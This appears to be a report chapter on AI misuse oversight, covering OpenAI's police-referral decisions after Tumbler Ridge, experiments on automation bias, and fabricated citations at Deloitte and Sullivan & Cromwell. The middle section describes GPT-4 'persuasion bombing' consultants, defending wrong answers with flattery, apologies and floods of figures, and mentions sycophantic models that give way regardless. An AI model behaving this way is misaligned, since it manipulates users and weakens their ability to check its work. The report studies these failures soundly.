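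It is not clear who made the decision. The earlier plaintiffs claim that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made it. In a statement of 2 September quoted by The Straits Times, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. Kwon also denied that the people who make these decisions do not prioritise safety. In November, Brian Fishman, who heads policy on strategic risks at OpenAI, told a British public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders that experts in the legal team make such judgement calls, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. Lawyers may weigh the risk of a wrongful report differently from an investigator who has read the messages.

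All sides agree that the software flagged the account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI considered the attacker dangerous enough to ban. If the Journal's sources and the plaintiffs are right, managers overruled an objection. If OpenAI's account is complete, the company applied its threshold and accepted the remaining risk. Either way, a more accurate classifier would have made little difference to the decision in June 2025, though better detection of repeat offenders might have led OpenAI to the second account.

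Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong the evidence was, because the messages are not public. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province. OpenAI has given it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was. A fair assessment would compare the account with the others that worried reviewers in 2025, most of which presumably belonged to people who did not attack anyone. No one knows what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack.

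In April, Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

### When to tell the police

OpenAI publicly described its policy in August 2025, two months after it banned the account. Under the rule Al-Sibai quotes, the company might refer a case if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Requiring an imminent threat protects people who are merely angry, but it also excludes someone who is planning carefully and has not set a date.

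OpenAI later loosened its referral criteria because, O'Leary explained, a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Under the new rules, the company would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which software flags possible violence. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon wanted more and asked the company to go back over every message it had flagged in the previous year and reassess whether to refer it to the RCMP.

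Referring a user to law enforcement can lead to an arrest and a conviction. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described where he would wait for her and claimed to have bought guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI's staff reviewed the conversations and reported him to the FBI, and the local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and got eight years' probation, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). But he had named a victim, a method and a deadline, so even the older criteria would probably have covered him. His case is therefore weak evidence of how well OpenAI handles vaguer threats.

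OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that there is no baseline for comparison. Without earlier totals, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the looser criteria affected the number of referrals. The figure also does not show how many referrals staff recommended but managers refused, or how many led the police to someone dangerous.

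Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, all sent to the American clearing house for such reports. They are probably more common partly because reviewers can identify illegal material without predicting what its owner will do next.

The main argument against reporting more people is that most of them will be innocent. In the invented example above, reviewers deal with about 100,000 false flags a day. Even if they correctly dismissed 99 per cent of these, they would report about 1,000 innocent people a day, alongside at most 900 real cases. OpenAI has made a similar point, according to Seek Your Sounds, saying that a police visit to a user's home can be distressing. Such a visit might be especially dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

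Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that a lower threshold for reporting users to the police would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He says the same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, and so to almost everything people write. He thinks Canada should first require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and how many reports they make to the police. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that other experts also urged caution when the federal government threatened a new law.

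British Columbia responds that OpenAI already had the attacker's name, e-mail address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. But the policy left that decision to the company, as Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting' school shooter* (2026) notes. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, also points to the lack of any rule on what AI companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour.

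Privacy is a strong argument against automatic reports or a general duty to refer anyone who says something violent, but it is weaker in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where people had already read the messages and, by several accounts, some wanted to call the police. A company could keep a high threshold for most flags and still require a second, independent decision whenever trained reviewers recommend a referral and a manager disagrees. This would add few reports and record each disagreement. OpenAI could also publish how many recommendations its managers reject, without revealing anything about individual users.

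OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. It is also using software to do more before a case reaches the police. Bot Mutiny summarises changes the company announced on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and will answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs. OpenAI is also working on letting ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. These measures can cover far more people than any team of reviewers could, and a mistaken refusal does much less damage than a mistaken visit from the police. But a user whose conversation ends can open another chatbot, including one that runs on their own computer and that no company monitors.

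## Experiments on teaching people to check a model's answers

Usage monitoring would not flag the wrong answer about the supplier's contract, so the purchasing employee has to catch it herself. Responsible AI teams therefore teach their colleagues to check a model's answers, and they must be able to do this when nobody from the team is present.

The main obstacle is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer when their own judgement or other evidence should correct it. Researchers can measure it by showing people a model's answer that the researchers know is wrong and counting how many accept it. The best-known experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, which made more mistakes than current ones. Their results are a poor guide to how often models are wrong today, but still useful evidence of how people respond to wrong answers.

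### The consultants and the clothing company

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports an experiment that Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran with academics from Harvard, MIT and other universities in May and June 2023. The title refers to how a model may handle one task well and fail at another that looks no harder. Of the 758 junior consultants who took part, 385 developed ideas for a new product, a task that suited OpenAI's GPT-4. The other 373 worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong.

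The problem was about Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. Each consultant had up to an hour to read interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial results, then write a short note telling the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue. Graders marked each choice right or wrong.

*Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a One Useful Thing blog post by one of the researchers, explains that a suitable problem was hard to find because GPT-4 was surprisingly capable and skilled people would consistently beat it on few tasks. The researchers eventually used the model's blind spots to make sure it would give a wrong but convincing answer. The experiment therefore measures the damage when a model fails, not how often models fail in a consultant's ordinary work.

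The researchers randomly divided the consultants into three groups.

| Group | Share who chose the right brand |
|---|---|
| No AI | about 85% |
| GPT-4 without training | about 70% |
| GPT-4 after a 30-minute training session | about 60% |

*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment, reports 85 per cent for the group without AI. One Useful Thing puts the consultants who used GPT-4 at between 60 and 70 per cent, and BCG's account confirms that those with training did worse than those without. BCG also reports that GPT-4 made performance 23 per cent worse, in relative terms. The two GPT-4 groups averaged about 65 per cent, which is 20 percentage points below the group without AI, and 20 is a little under a quarter of 85.

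The consultants had good reason to try, because taking part counted towards their annual bonuses and BCG named the top 20 per cent to their managers. Skill gave them only limited protection, as even those who had done best on a similar problem without AI did 17 per cent worse when they used GPT-4. Many participants later told the researchers that they had found GPT-4's reasons very convincing, although it had produced them after making its recommendation.

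### Why the training failed

Trainers explained good ways to use GPT-4, showed an example, and let the consultants practise on a problem they had just solved without it. They also described the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for business problems, showed a case in which its reasoning failed, and cautioned the consultants against relying on it heavily. Many awareness courses in ordinary companies probably cover less than this training did.

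The evidence that training failed to protect people is strong, because the 25-point gap between the trained group and the group without AI is far too large to be due to chance. It is less certain that training did harm. Each GPT-4 group had about 120 members, and with groups of that size, a gap of ten points or more between them would appear about one time in ten even if training had no effect. The researchers adjusted their results for more than 20 characteristics, such as education and earlier experience with AI, which may make the comparison more precise, but the evidence of harm is still weaker than the evidence that training did not help.

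Candelon and colleagues wondered whether training had made the consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. This is plausible. People often overestimate how well they can spot a model's mistakes, according to *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice*, a newsletter item about research at MIT and the consultancy Accenture. But the warning may also have had little effect because it came in the middle of a session that mostly taught people to get more out of GPT-4. Nobody tested a session that consisted only of the warning, so the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

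The results from the new-product task make training harder still. Consultants who used GPT-4 did 40 per cent better than those without it, and the more they changed its draft, the lower their work tended to rank. Someone who learned from this to leave GPT-4's drafts alone would have done badly on the Kleding problem. But if a course teaches only distrust, employees will spend time making good drafts worse. They need to know which kind of task they have, which is hard to tell from a fluent answer because it looks much the same in both.

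The experiment also gives reason to distrust completion rates, such as Microsoft's 99 per cent, as a measure of whether training works. The BCG session could have had a completion rate of 100 per cent, yet the people who completed it did worse than colleagues who had no AI.

### When consultants argued with GPT-4

Some of the consultants suspected that GPT-4 was wrong and told it so. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied these conversations in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the study covered 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers to the Kleding problem, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

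Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244 rather than 72, but both figures can be right. About two-thirds of the 373 people who worked on the Kleding problem had GPT-4, or roughly 244, so the 72 were probably the ones who challenged it. The number of prompts fits this reading, since 72 people would each have had to send about 60 in an hour, while 244 would have sent about 18 each. If this reading is right, fewer than a third of the consultants with GPT-4 questioned its answer in the chat, though others may have checked it against the spreadsheet without saying so.

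The consultants who challenged GPT-4 checked its facts, pointed out flaws or simply pushed back, as Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, summarise it. The researchers then sorted GPT-4's replies using Aristotle's three means of persuasion:

- **Ethos**, or credibility: apologising for an error while making it seem minor, or setting out calculations conspicuously.
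- **Logos**, or logic: adding figures and comparisons that supported the original recommendation.
- **Pathos**, or emotion: praising the consultant's judgement, or writing "we" as if the two were partners.

The researchers found that GPT-4's replies escalated as consultants kept challenging it. It first responded with more statistics supporting its conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. After further challenges, it combined all of these tactics. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

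In one exchange, GPT-4's reply included an apology for the confusion and a statement that the consultant's material did not seem to contain any financial data. The researchers counted this as an appeal to credibility because it shifted the blame to the user. But the financial results were in a separate spreadsheet, so if the consultant had not copied them into the chat, the statement was accurate and a good analyst would have said the same.

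This example shows a weakness in the coding, which counts an apology as ethos, a figure as logos and agreement as pathos, so almost any polite and relevant reply fits a category. It is more telling that GPT-4 changed its manner but kept its conclusion. The coding describes what GPT-4 wrote, but does not by itself show how many consultants changed their minds because of it.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, also objects that the model dates from 2023. He doubts that the case has a correct answer, and he thinks a model asked to validate its answer only imitates how people respond to the same request. He is right about the model's age. His doubt about the answer is less persuasive, because about 85 per cent of the consultants without AI independently chose the same brand. If several brands were equally defensible, their choices would probably have varied more. People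 do defend their work when challenged, but this supports the researchers' practical point, since an employee checking a colleague's figures should look at the accounts as well as ask the colleague.

Between 60 and 70 per cent of the consultants gave the right answer even with a model that was bound to mislead them, so Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, went too far when she told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". A company that relied on GPT-4 alone for the Kleding problem would have done much worse, but a company that assumed the consultants caught nearly everything would have been wrong.

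### Arguing is different from checking

When the purchasing employee disputes the chatbot's reading of the contract, its response does not tell her much about the contract. A sycophantic model may give way whether or not its reading was right, while one that behaves like GPT-4 in the Kleding conversations may defend a wrong answer.

Invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the chatbot's first answer about a contract is right 80 per cent of the time. When a user challenges it, the chatbot stands by 80 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. If it stands by its answer, the chance that the answer is right becomes

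(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 84 per cent.

If the employee also reads a cancellation clause correctly 95 per cent of the time, whatever the chatbot told her, the same calculation gives the other results.

| What happens | Chance that the first answer was right |
|---|---|
| She has not checked yet | 80% |
| The chatbot defends its answer | 84% |
| The chatbot withdraws its answer | 67% |
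| The contract seems to agree with the answer | 99% |
| The contract seems to disagree | 17% |

The user could argue with the chatbot for half an hour and end up only slightly better informed. In this example, the chatbot's first answer is probably still right even after the chatbot withdraws it. Reading the contract for two minutes would nearly settle the matter, because its wording does not depend on what the chatbot wrote or how politely.

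The calculation assumes that the chatbot's answer has not influenced how she reads the clause. If she expects to find a right to cancel, she may read the clause too generously, so it would be better to read it before the chatbot's explanation.

Talking to the model can still be useful. BCG's researchers thought that a consultant could solve the Kleding problem by prompting GPT-4 to think more carefully. The purchasing employee can ask the model for the clause's number and exact wording so that she can check the contract faster. She gets into difficulty only if she relies on the model's reply instead of checking the contract.

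A second model is a more doubtful source of evidence. Walsh reports that the researchers suggest companies run "judge agents", language models that criticise other models' output. These could examine every answer, which no group of people could do. But two models trained on similar text may miss the same errors, and Microsoft's researchers' doubts about automated grading apply here too. A judge agent would give better evidence if it read the contract as well as the chatbot's answer.

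### Doctors with 20 hours of training

The half-hour session might have failed only because it was too short. For a trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically.

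Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o as well as conventional medical resources. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. The other half got advice without these errors.

Physicians with the error-free advice scored about 85 per cent on average, and those with the flawed advice about 73 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about twice as large.

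All 44 physicians in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. Doctors without it might have done even worse. There was also no group without AI, so part of the gap may have come from good advice raising one group above its normal level, rather than from bad advice harming the other. The trial was small, and a written case differs from a patient who can answer questions. Still, a substantial problem remained after 20 hours of training, even though the physicians could use other medical resources.

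### Knowing, spotting and acting

A course on checking a model's answers can teach employees that models make mistakes, help them spot a particular mistake, or get them to act on it when they are short of time. It can achieve one of these without the others.

The consultants in the BCG session had been warned that GPT-4 can fail and had seen it do so, yet many of them accepted its answer within the next hour or so. Most employees who use chatbots have probably heard that these tools make things up, so another general reminder is unlikely to add much.

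People may know less about how a model presents its answers. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about "dark patterns", design features or behaviour that steer users in ways that may not serve them. Participants sometimes regarded such behaviour as ordinary assistance, and they disagreed about whether the company, the model or the user was responsible. A course could usefully show employees examples of flattery or of too many unrequested figures, which they may otherwise mistake for good service.

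Spotting a particular mistake takes knowledge of the subject and something to compare the answer with. The consultants had both. About 85 per cent of the group without AI chose the right brand, so most of the people misled by GPT-4 could presumably have solved the problem alone. They either did not use that ability or abandoned their own reasoning for GPT-4's persuasive answer. A purchasing employee who has never learned to read a termination clause lacks the knowledge to check an answer about one, and a lesson on contracts would help her more than a lesson on AI.

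Acting on a suspicion can mean missing a deadline. Suppose an employee notices at a quarter to five that the chatbot's answer does not quite match the contract clause, and her manager wants the cancellation notice sent by five. She can send it, or she can miss the deadline because of a doubt she may not be able to explain. The course has worked if she has the doubt, but whether she acts on it depends largely on her manager. The experiments with consultants and doctors had time limits, but neither compared people who had plenty of time with people who had little, so they do not show how much of the problem comes from time pressure.

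Better models may make it harder to teach people to check answers. If a chatbot gets one contract question in ten wrong, an employee who asks 40 questions a week will get about four wrong answers a week and has a good reason to keep checking. If it gets one in 200 wrong, she will get a wrong answer about once every five weeks. Checking every answer will then seem like a waste of time, because most checks will find no error. She will make fewer mistakes overall, but she may be less likely to catch a serious error when the chatbot makes one.

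### Changing the tool as well as the user

A company can also change the tool so that it prompts employees to look again. Gosline, Zhang and colleagues tested this in an experiment by MIT and Accenture, described in *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. One of them was Accenture's global responsible AI lead, so this is an example of responsible AI staff measuring whether an idea works before recommending it.

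In an experiment described in MIT Sloan Management Review, participants wrote executive summaries of two company profiles. They received text from ChatGPT and the prompts that had produced it, and could find and cite any other sources. The researchers added what they call friction by using highlighting to draw attention to possible errors and omissions in the text. They hoped this would make people think more deliberately instead of accepting the text as it stood.

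Gosline and colleagues found that some friction could increase accuracy without significantly increasing the time the task took. This is encouraging, because employees tend to ignore or switch off anything that slows them down. It also fits the results from BCG. The reminder appears beside the sentence that needs checking, so employees don't have to remember it as they would a warning from a training session.

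However, participants had 70 hours to submit their work, so the experiment is little evidence of how an employee with fifteen minutes would do. Highlighting also relies on software to pick out doubtful passages, and if the software misses an error, the employee may trust the unmarked passage more than she otherwise would. People might also stop noticing the highlighting after a month. Accenture sells advice on using AI, so it benefits from a finding that cheap changes make AI safer, though the involvement of MIT researchers is some reassurance.

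Experience may also make people more resistant to a model's persuasion. In *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders*, participants who talked to a model became less persuaded as the experiment went on. They may have learned to recognise its style, or the novelty may have worn off. This suggests that practice with a persuasive model could be more useful than hearing about one. But people who become harder to persuade in general will also reject good answers, so a course should measure how often they reject good answers as well as bad ones.

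### What a useful course would contain

The experiments support some parts of a course much better than others.

| Part of the course | Evidence in its favour | Main weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that models make mistakes, with an example | Employees need this before anything else makes sense | It did not protect the BCG consultants |
| Forming a view before reading the model's answer | Consultants without GPT-4 usually found the right answer | No group formed a view first and then used GPT-4 |
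| Checking costly answers against a source outside the chat | GPT-4 defended wrong answers when users challenged it | The doctors had other sources and many still went wrong |
| Recognising flattery and floods of data | People became less persuaded by a model with experience | They may also have become less willing to accept good answers |
| Practice on real work documents with planted errors | Planted errors revealed the doctors' weakness | The trial used them to test people, not to teach them |
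| Highlighting in the tool itself | Accuracy rose in the MIT and Accenture experiment | Participants had a generous deadline |
| Time to check, and permission to miss a deadline | Common sense | The experiments did not test it |

Walsh also reports the researchers' advice to ask a model for neutral, academic answers instead of confident, narrative ones. A plainer style might make a wrong answer less persuasive without correcting it. The study of the 72 consultants did not test whether following this advice helps.

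The most promising approach is to have employees practise spotting planted errors and then build a firm habit of checking answers outside the chat. For the purchasing department, a trainer could take 20 old contracts whose outcome the company knows, have a chatbot answer questions about them, and change a few of the answers. Employees would decide which answers to accept and then find out immediately which were wrong. They would also learn how long it takes to find a clause, and so which questions are worth checking. Ten minutes of checking is justified for an answer that could cost the company £50,000, but not for a suggested opening line in an e-mail. This design is a reasonable guess from the evidence, and it could fail as the BCG session did.

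A responsible AI team can test whether its training course works by running its own trial. It could give the course to a random half of the employees who volunteer, wait a month, and then ask all the volunteers to do a normal piece of work in which some of the model's answers are wrong. The delay matters because the BCG consultants used GPT-4 soon after their training, when they should have remembered it best. If 60 per cent of untrained employees catch a typical error and the team hopes to raise this to 75 per cent, it would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. A large company could manage that. The team should also count how many correct answers employees reject, since a course that makes people reject everything would otherwise look like a success.

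A company's trial of its training would be useful even if it showed that the training worked poorly. Some laws require companies to train staff who use AI, and a company can usually show that it held a course. But if its own trial finds that four in ten employees still miss a typical error after the course, managers can no longer rely on training alone to catch errors in contracts or medical advice. They would have to pay for a second reader, limit what employees use the chatbot for, or knowingly accept the remaining errors.

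## Deloitte Australia's report and employees' everyday use of AI

Deloitte Australia, the local arm of a global consultancy, had trained its staff to check a language model's output against the original sources. In July 2025, a team that had taken this training gave the Australian government a report with footnotes citing books that do not exist. Deloitte was a deployer in this case. Two government departments later released their correspondence with the firm under freedom-of-information law, so outsiders can follow the failure almost day by day.

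### The invented sources

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which includes the software that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte had to compare the software's code with the law and the department's policy. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and the final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long.

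Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed a footnote citing a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside her field. He alerted the media and said he had found up to 20 errors, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*.

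On 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked about four of the cited works. Crawford confirmed that two of them, both books attributed to her, did not exist. The newspaper could find no trace of the third, an article attributed to Carolyn Adams. The fourth was a real article by Terry Carney, cited under the wrong title.

Five days later the newspaper reported that Deloitte had also included a false quotation from a federal judge about the burden of proof in a case on "robo-debt", a government scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically. The judge's orders contain neither the quoted words nor the paragraphs that Deloitte cited. Rudge thought this worse than the invented books, because Deloitte had misstated the law to a government that relied on the report.

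### What Deloitte disclosed about AI

Deloitte's first explanation did not mention AI. On the afternoon of the newspaper's enquiry, Deloitte sent the department a draft press statement, which is among the e-mails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). According to the draft, the content of each article was accurate and "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources".

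Eleven days later the firm gave a fuller account in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released. Deloitte had proposed using a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the welfare system's code and had listed risks and safeguards. The employment department had agreed. But at the end of the project, staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI platform, to shorten a summary of the robo-debt case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte confirmed that these tools had introduced errors into the citations.

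Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, replied that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was the cause. Her letter, in a further set of documents from the department, also records Deloitte's admission that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. She asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte did so, which left it with almost four-fifths of its fee.

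Deloitte delivered corrected versions on 26 September, after a review under its Chief Risk Officer. It kept all its findings and recommendations. It also told the department about adding a note on AI to the report, but the note it described covers the code analysis, which had not caused the errors. The department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its web page *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*.

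Deloitte's claim that staff used AI only to tidy existing citations fits some errors better than others. The employment department checked every reference and listed Deloitte's replacements for the faulty ones. Deloitte replaced one of the invented books attributed to Crawford with a chapter she co-wrote for a 2021 volume from the same publisher. A model could have garbled the chapter's details into a book. But Deloitte replaced an invented article on social security, attributed to Adams, with an article about the office of the Information Commissioner from a different journal and year. Formatting is unlikely to turn a citation of the real article into the invented one. Two web addresses in the footnotes also end in repeated fragments of site names joined by plus signs, which look like text copied from a chatbot's search results. Rudge said that Deloitte had cited his colleagues as "tokens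 of legitimacy" without reading them, and the Adams footnote supports his claim.

### Where a person could have caught it

The first opportunity to catch the problem came when Deloitte proposed using AI. A responsible AI team can easily intervene at this stage by reading the proposal and refusing or changing it. But the proposal concerned analysing the code of software that decides whether people lose their benefits, which sounds much riskier than tidying footnotes. A reviewer who asked only about that main task would have missed the footnotes, where things went wrong. A better form would also include a question about whether anyone planned to use AI to write, summarise or reference the final document.

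The person who asked for the citations could then have searched for each title, which takes a minute or two. A responsible AI team can influence this step through training and the tool itself. According to Deloitte's letter, everyone on the team had learned about the technology's limitations and the need to check all output against its sources. Since MyAssist is Deloitte's own platform, the firm could also have made it look up each reference in a library catalogue, or warn users who asked it to complete a reference.

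Reviewers inside Deloitte had another chance to catch the errors. In its September letter, the firm wrote that staff had reviewed the output in line with its policies, and had corrected some errors but missed others. A month later its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised in a letter from Deloitte (2025) because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". If reviewers followed the procedure and still didn't notice that a cited book does not exist, Deloitte needs a stricter procedure; otherwise it needs a way to notice when people skip the procedure. Gorton wrote after the Chief Risk Officer's review and probably knew more, though a firm also benefits from blaming one team's lapse rather than its own procedures.

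A small spot check would probably have caught the problem. The department checked 141 numbered footnotes in the final report, and at least 11 of them cite one of the four works in the newspaper's first enquiry. Someone who looked up 10 footnotes at random would have had a 57 per cent chance of picking at least one of these 11. Looking up 20 would have raised the chance to 83 per cent and taken less than two hours, at five minutes each. The chance of picking a footnote with an untraceable source was higher still, because the department's staff could not find about ten other cited works either.

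The client also had chances to catch the errors. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), dated 18 June, already cited one of the invented books attributed to Crawford. On 1 July an official in the employment department sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", including faulty links in 11 footnotes. She or a colleague had evidently tried the links in the footnotes, but the invented books had no links, so this check could not reveal them. The timetable allowed one day for the department's remaining comments and one for Deloitte's corrections.

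The released correspondence does not show managers dismissing any objection. Deloitte knew in general that models make things up and had decided that training and review were enough protection, but the errors went unnoticed. A responsible AI team could have influenced every stage inside the firm, but only by setting rules and building tools in advance. It could not have read this report or the many others that a large consultancy produces.

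Rudge caught the problem because he happened to know Crawford's work. In October the Department of Finance asked Deloitte how it had ensured that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere", according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). By December the partner responsible was leaving the firm. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, said the departure of "one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture.

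By then another case had come to light. Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that Deloitte's health report for a Canadian provincial government cited non-existent studies under real researchers' names.

### Sullivan & Cromwell: stricter training, similar errors

An incident from 2026 gives reason to doubt that more rigorous training would have prevented Deloitte's problem. On 9 April the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the insolvency of Prince Global Holdings. The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026).

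Sullivan & Cromwell required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and it tracked and verified completion. The modules warned specifically about invented cases and inaccurate quotations. They instructed lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to the firm's letter to the judge, quoted in Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. The firm admitted that its lawyers had not followed this policy. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* adds that the firm's standard review then failed to detect the errors.

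The firm had warned its lawyers about exactly this mistake, but the warning did not prevent it, much as a warning did not protect the consultants in the BCG experiment. One bad motion doesn't show how often such training fails, and the same training may have prevented many others. The opposing lawyers, from Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors because they had a strong motive to check every citation, which most readers of a consultancy's report do not have.

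Outsiders also exposed the errors at two of Deloitte's largest competitors. In May 2026 EY withdrew a Canadian study of loyalty programmes after GPTZero, which makes software to detect AI-written text, found invented data and a citation to a McKinsey report that does not exist. The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations* notes that the study was marketing, not client work. A month later, according to Constantin's *KPMG pulled its AI report* (2026), KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after several organisations denied its claims about them. GPTZero profits from such discoveries, but anyone can check whether a cited report exists. Nobody outside these firms knows how many similar errors their own reviewers caught.

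### How many employees hide their use or skip the checking

The best-known figures on everyday use come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a survey that University of Melbourne researchers led with KPMG and published in 2025. They questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025.

| What employees reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Relying on AI output without evaluating it | 66% |
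| Hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own | 57% |
| Making mistakes in their work because of AI | 56% |
| Uploading company information to public AI tools | 48% |

Only about two in five employees said their employer had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Many of the others had little way of knowing whether their use was allowed, so unapproved use, often called shadow AI, may be less defiant than the term suggests.

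The figures are self-reported, and employees who hide their AI use from a manager may also hide it from a survey, which would make the true share higher. People may believe they evaluated an answer when they only skimmed it, and they cannot report mistakes they never noticed. In a single percentage, someone who once accepted a suggested subject line also counts the same as someone who copies unread legal advice every day. KPMG sells advice on managing AI and benefits from worrying results, though the university's role is some reassurance. The survey is good evidence that these habits are widespread, but not of how much damage they do. It also predates the spread of agents that act on a user's behalf.

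Training records have a similar weakness. If employees can have a chatbot answer the questions at the end of a course, a pass mark may be weak evidence of what they know. In December 2025 Australian officials told senators that they were asking about AI's role in exam cheating at KPMG, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

### What a deployer can control

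A deployer can decide which tools its employees get, what they may do with them and who checks the result.

| Control | What it can catch or prevent | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | Company data going to services the employer has no contract with | A bad use of a good tool, such as completing citations in MyAssist |
| Access limits | Use by untrained staff, or with sensitive files | Mistakes by people who have access, as at Sullivan & Cromwell |
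| Logs of prompts and answers | The origin of an error, and patterns across a department | Use on a personal phone, and wrong answers that look ordinary |
| Sign-off by a named person | Errors that this person actually looks for | Anything the person approves without reading |
| Spot checks | Errors that are common in the work sampled | Rare errors, however serious |

Approved tools and access limits mainly protect data. They would keep the purchasing department's contracts off public websites, but the chatbot could still misread the cancellation clause. Logs are more useful after a mistake than before it, because nobody has time to read them all. If the supplier's bill arrives, the company can use the logs to find out whether the employee misunderstood a correct answer or accepted a wrong one, and whether her colleagues got the same wrong answer about other contracts.

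Sign-off comes closest to preventing the mistake, provided the signer confirms a specific act. A manager who signs "approved" may have read only the summary, but signing "I have opened the contract and read clause 14" without doing so would be a lie. At Deloitte, the equivalent would have been a named person confirming that every cited work existed and supported the sentence citing it. This takes time, so a company should require it only where an error would have serious consequences. Spot checks can then test whether people did what they signed for.

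Clients can add their own controls. After Deloitte's Canadian report, the government changed its tender documents to require bidders to disclose "all intended uses of AI", according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. A similar requirement in Australia would probably have covered the code analysis, but it might not have covered the footnotes, since the team may not have intended to use AI on them when it bid.

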